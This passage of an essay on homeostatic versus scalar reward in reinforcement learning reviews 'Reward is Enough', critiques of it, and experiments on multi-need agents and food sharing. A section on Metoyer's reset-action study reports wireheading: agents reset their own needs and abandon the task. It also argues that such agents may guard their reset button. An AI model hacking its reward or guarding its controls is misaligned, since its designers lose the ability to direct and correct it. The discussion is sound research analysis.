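| Orchard | 0 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Stream | 10 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Meadow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 50.9 |

Lower numbers are better in the last two columns. If the weights add up to 1, the meadow always scores 6 and at least one of the other two, the orchard or the stream, scores 5 or less, so no choice of weights makes the meadow best. The drive formula ranks the meadow best because it penalises one large deficit more than two moderate ones.

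So the homeostatic drive is a counterexample to the broad form of the objection, because it combines several needs into one number and changes how much each need counts relative to the others as the animal's state changes.

A single number can't represent an animal's preferences if its priorities are strict, so that it would refuse any amount of food to avoid the slightest loss of safety, and food and safety can both vary continuously. But animals seem to make trade-offs, even with pain. Barto mentions rats that crossed electrified grids to explore new places.

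The critics also argue that a vector helps an agent adapt. When its priorities change, an agent that learns only from a total may have to relearn its behaviour, but one that keeps a separate forecast for each objective can reweight those forecasts. Animals can adjust quickly too. In a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter fed them well before a test, they immediately ran more slowly, without first learning that the food was now less rewarding.

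A homeostatic agent can sense that it is full, but it may still need to learn how to behave in that state. Separate forecasts would solve this. They are also compatible with a scalar reward, because a brain might use them to maximise one overall number. Sutton's distinction between the problem and the solution applies here too, with maximising that number as the problem and the forecasts as part of the solution.

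In the same interview, Sutton argued that people's many goals are parts of a single one. Someone who buys an expensive car may not be able to afford a nice house, and people are good at making such choices. He called the idea that a single number represents all these goals his "null hypothesis" and said he would keep it for as long as he could. It is a reasonable starting point because an animal has only one body and must settle on one action at a time, but making choices doesn't prove that an animal is maximising a single number.

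### Whether the hypothesis could fail

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* in 2021, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He objected that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the pursuit of reward. He compared them to the student in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

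Sutton came close to conceding this when he told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But nobody defines memory or language as the ability to collect reward, so the claim that a good pebble collector needs them is not true by definition, and it might be false.

Defenders of "Reward is Enough" can explain away almost any failure. If an agent never develops language, they can say that its world was too simple or that it was a poor learner, because Silver and colleagues don't specify how complex the world or how good the learner must be. A fair test would fix the environment, the learning algorithm and the amount of experience in advance, and vary only the reward. The claim that many different rewards can produce intelligence would gain support if agents developed similar abilities whether they were rewarded for reducing hunger,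 collecting pebbles or keeping a battery charged, and would lose support if only one of these rewards produced those abilities.

Roitblat also argues that reward can select among options but can't create them. The example given is a mouse in a cave, which does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. This is a weak counterexample, because Silver and colleagues treat the mouse's body as part of its environment, so the best policy for a mouse is limited to what its body can do, which doesn't include flying.

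His point about AlphaZero is stronger. Its designers gave it the rules, a method of searching through moves and a representation of the board that left it only to choose a move. Silver's team later removed some of this help in MuZero, which mastered many games without knowing their rules at the start (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). People still chose the games and decided what counted as success.

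### The authors' later views

Slides for an early 2025 lecture at McGill University on "Reward is Enough" offer "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. They describe the paper as a thought experiment and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough to test it. The slides don't name a lecturer, but Doina Precup, one of the paper's four authors, taught the course with Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz, so the suggestion may be hers.

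Sutton and Silver have since founded companies to pursue learning from experience. Sutton said that "having a goal is a central part of the mind" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast about his company, Oak Lab. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin describe its aim in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training. Both projects centre on experience and goals, but neither description ties those goals to bodily needs.

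Silver and Sutton (2025) address the source of reward directly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that agents should learn from "grounded" rewards, which are signals that measure the effects of the agents' actions in the world. If someone eats a cake and reports how it tasted, that report is a grounded reward, whereas an expert's score for a recipe nobody has baked reflects only the expert's opinion. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes hunger, pleasure and pain alongside profit, exam results and energy consumption, and they give bodily signals no special status.

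They still think one such signal "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence", but they recognise that people want an assistant they can direct, so they propose a reward that changes with the user's goal. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count into one number for the agent to maximise. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the network over time. They suggest this could stop an agent from covering the world in paperclips, though they admit it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

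This resembles the experiments by Singh and Barto, with the user's satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness. The fitness assistant's reward depends on the state of a living body, much as a homeostatic reward does, but the body is the user's, so the assistant would serve a bodily need without having any of its own.

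## Experiments on artificial agents with and without needs of their own

### The case for internal needs

A video game awards points, but an animal in the wild receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to infer their value. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". Homeostatic theory offers a solution, because the animal can calculate reward from its own internal state. Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire setpoints for goals such as financial stability and professional status.

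The paradox concerns animals, whereas programmers can give a machine whatever rewards they like, so the case for machines with needs requires another argument. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made one in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They proposed robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that would have to look after themselves. They expected these robots to have their own source of motivation and to work better across a range of environments. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, define this vulnerability as a loop in which the body's state affects the agent's ability to look after it, so recovery gets harder as the agent declines.

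Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, connect the source of reward to agency. If an engineer supplies an agent's reward, they write, its norms are "borrowed, not generated". Adding setpoints doesn't settle where norms originate, because an animal's setpoints come from evolution, and evolution can only start once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon trace norms back to the simplest such thing, perhaps a set of chemical reactions that keeps rebuilding its own container. It can succeed or fail at persisting even though no one set it that goal.

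Experiments can test one claim in these arguments, that needs make an agent more capable. The other claim, that needs make an agent's goals its own, is much harder to test because researchers chose the setpoints of every agent described below.

### One learner or several

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared two ways of building an agent with four needs. The agent moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. Each of its four internal variables started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. One version had a single neural network that learned from the fall in overall drive. The other had four smaller networks, each of which learned only from its own variable. Together, the four had as many adjustable parameters as the single network. To choose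 a move, the second version added up the four networks' forecasts.

The single learner improved as the researchers lengthened its initial period of random moves, up to 10,000 of the 30,000 steps. The four-part agent did as well or better with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need provides exploration for the others, so that when thirst leads the agent to water, the network for hunger also learns about places it would not have led the agent to.

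Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The four-part agent kept the other three variables steady, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover. The researchers credit the separate networks, but the single learner may have failed because its reward for correcting the other variables had almost disappeared. With the exponents they used in the drive formula, n = 4 and m = 2, one large unmet need shrinks the reward for meeting the others. When one variable is stuck 15 units from its setpoint, correcting a deviation of 1 in another earns the single learner about 0.002 instead of 1, while a separate network still earns 1.

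The later journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments, and finds that separate learners also cope better as the number of needs grows. This supports keeping a separate forecast for each need, which an agent can do while maximising a single reward. But both agents had needs, so the comparison can't show whether having needs helps.

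### Movement as a by-product of hunger

Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, trained agents that had to control their own movements at a low level. Of the homeostatic rewards they compared, reduction in drive worked best. In a 2024 paper in *Neural Networks*, the same team found that agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of controlling their internal states. The agents had to move to reach food, so they needed no separate reward for movement. According to Laurencon and colleagues, the total reward also included a penalty for movement. Yoshida and other colleagues then applied the approach to a physical robot, and Yoshida and colleagues cite this work in their review as evidence that the approach works outside simulation.

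"Reward is Enough" predicts this kind of result, and a reward for capturing food would presumably teach movement too.

Laurencon and colleagues also report that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is closer to a comparison of agents with and without needs, but it tests both on a goal that only one of them has. An agent that earns a point for each piece of food is rewarded for overeating. A fairer comparison would score both agents on something neither is rewarded for, such as how quickly they learn a new task.

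### When agents share food

Capuchin monkeys sometimes pass food through a mesh to a neighbour that has none. Yoshida and Man simulated a simple version of this with two agents, a Possessor with access to food and a Partner that can do nothing. Each agent has high or low energy. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can either eat or pass food to the Partner, and the episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

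Yoshida and Man gave the Possessor a drive based on surprise, about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3 when it was low. They then compared four versions of the Possessor, training each one 20 times:

| What the Possessor had | Did it learn to keep both agents fed? |
|---|---|
| Only its own drive | No |
| Its own drive, and a view of the Partner's energy | No |
| Its own drive plus 0.5 times the Partner's | Yes, by passing food often |
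| The combined drive and the view | Yes, with more of the passing when the Partner was low |

The pattern held when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor. In another version of that task, the Possessor could not read the Partner's energy directly. It saw an outward "expression" instead, which it learned to interpret from how its own expressions matched its own energy. Episodes lasted about 350 steps on average when the Possessor only used this information, about 2,150 when the Partner's estimated drive counted toward its own drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both. A Partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats would last 333 steps, so the Possessors that only used the information seem to have barely helped it.

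In the simplest task, one can predict the selfish result without running the simulation. Passing food always risks leaving the Possessor low on energy, while eating does not. The Partner's death ends the episode, but a well-fed Possessor loses nothing by this, because an agent at its setpoint can gain no further reward. With a reward of 1 for every step of the episode, even a selfish Possessor would have had a reason to feed the Partner. Yoshida and Man did not try such a reward. Their results show that sharing requires some reason to keep the Partner alive, but that reason need not be a shared drive.

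In a third task, both agents could move, and occasional accidents left one unable to move until the other fed it. Helping could in principle have benefited the helper later, but agents without a shared drive did not learn to help. They may not have looked far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away count for very little, and an agent had only about a 5% chance of an accident in any 100 steps.

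Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. These experiments don't contradict them, since all the Possessors had the same actions and learning algorithm. But the reward determined whether a Possessor fed its Partner or let it starve, so the choice of reward can still greatly affect how an agent treats others.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

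Wireheading means raising the reward signal directly instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. Homeostatic reward looks like a poor target for wireheading, because an agent can never gain more reward than its initial drive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit protects an agent from wireheading in practice.

In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with more for getting there sooner. The agent also had artificial needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned extra reward for reducing the sum of the squares of the three needs. Metoyer then gave some agents one more action, which reset all three needs to zero.

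Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in none of 20 with it.

The trained agents did not follow the best policy. The needs could yield at most 0.75 points, a limit Metoyer derives in the same way as Keramati and Gutkin's result. On 200 sampled layouts of the maze, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then solved the task could earn at least 1.46 points, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door, and their choices stayed close to random.

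Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. With seven actions available, an agent acting at random would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode. This would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 before it had learned anything. The frequent small rewards from the reset might then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A small charge for each press solved the problem. These results are for one setting of the main task, with 20 runs each:

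| Reward | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task only | 11 |
| Task and needs, no reset | 20 |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

In the first two rows, the agents with needs apparently did better because they were rewarded for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the goal. Metoyer also tried needs that never grew back, and those agents learned at least as fast. When Metoyer rewarded only exploration, an ordinary bonus for unfamiliar views worked better than a need to see them. With the bonus, the agent learned the task in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 11 when the need grew slowly and none when it grew faster.

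Metoyer used one learning algorithm, with mostly the same settings throughout, and did not test changes to the setting that controls how strongly the algorithm favours random behaviour. Changing it might help, since the failed agents' behaviour remained so close to random.

### Whether satiety makes an agent safer

Some safety researchers favour homeostatic goals because an agent that can have enough of something has less reason to go to extremes. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that maximising a homeostatic variable without limit harms even that variable, as overeating harms the body. In response to the concern that such agents would be lazy, it argues that aiming for a target does not mean doing sloppy work, and that an agent asked for 100 paperclips need not keep guarding them after making them.

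The limit on reward left Metoyer's agents with no incentive to abandon their task, as its supporters intend, but the agents still failed to learn it. Failing to learn is fairly harmless, but the maze also contained nothing the agents could damage.

If the needs had been the agents' only source of reward, the best policy would have been to press the reset at every step, which would have kept the drive at zero and earned the full 0.75. A purely homeostatic agent that can reset its own gauges therefore has an incentive to stop working.

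A limit on reward does not necessarily limit an agent's effort. Because needs return, an agent that looks ahead may hoard food or guard its reset button to make future shortages less likely. Each further precaution helps less than the last, but may still help as long as the supply is uncertain.

### Language models

Large language models have no internal variables that they must keep within bounds. Developers first train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of text. Often, they then train the models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The reward depends on the answer, not on the condition of the machine running the model.

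In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much the second stage can add. It took a model that had only learned to predict text and, without first showing it worked solutions, trained it with rewards for correct answers and a required format. The reward training raised the model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

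Systems without bodily needs have reached high ability in mathematics and language, which is strong evidence that ability in those areas doesn't require such needs. The models learned from text written by people with bodies, whose needs may have shaped what they wrote about. But that would make needs part of the history of the training data, not something the model itself must have.

These results do not show that reward alone is enough. A model that learns by predicting text is given the right answer at every word, whereas a reward only scores what the model has already tried. A network that produced random characters would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have no reward to learn from. R1-Zero could improve because prediction had already taught it to solve some of the problems. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can learn by prediction, but they mainly mean prediction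 from its own experience, not from text written by others. Silver's current company aims to do without pre-training, and its success would be much better evidence for the 2021 conjecture.

### Ability and having a stake

Supporters of internal needs can accept all this and reply that an agent can be capable without having a stake in the result. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of AI designs inspired by how the body senses its internal state, Candia-Rivera (2026) writes that embodied AI can act adaptively "without genuine concern", because its designers impose its objectives. The same applies to a language model, which faces no consequences for a failed proof beyond a lower reward during training.

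By Yoshida and Man's definition, few of the homeostatic agents were very vulnerable either. When Dulberg's agent ran short of a resource, its reward fell, but it could move as well as before. The agents in Yoshida and Man's third task came closer to being vulnerable, because low energy stopped them moving. *Need is All You Need* describes a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The digits can raise or lower the network's learning rate, so it has to recognise them correctly to regulate its own ability to learn.

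Candia-Rivera suggests subtracting a penalty for internal instability from the task reward, so that success could not make up for internal collapse. Subtraction doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The designer would need to set a hard limit, or make the damage stop the agent from earning any more reward.

Even then, the agent would not meet Hamidi and Deacon's stricter standard, because a designer would still have decided what counted as damage. Nothing in these simulations has to keep itself in existence, either. When an agent's energy falls too low in Yoshida and Man's experiments, the program ends the episode and starts another.
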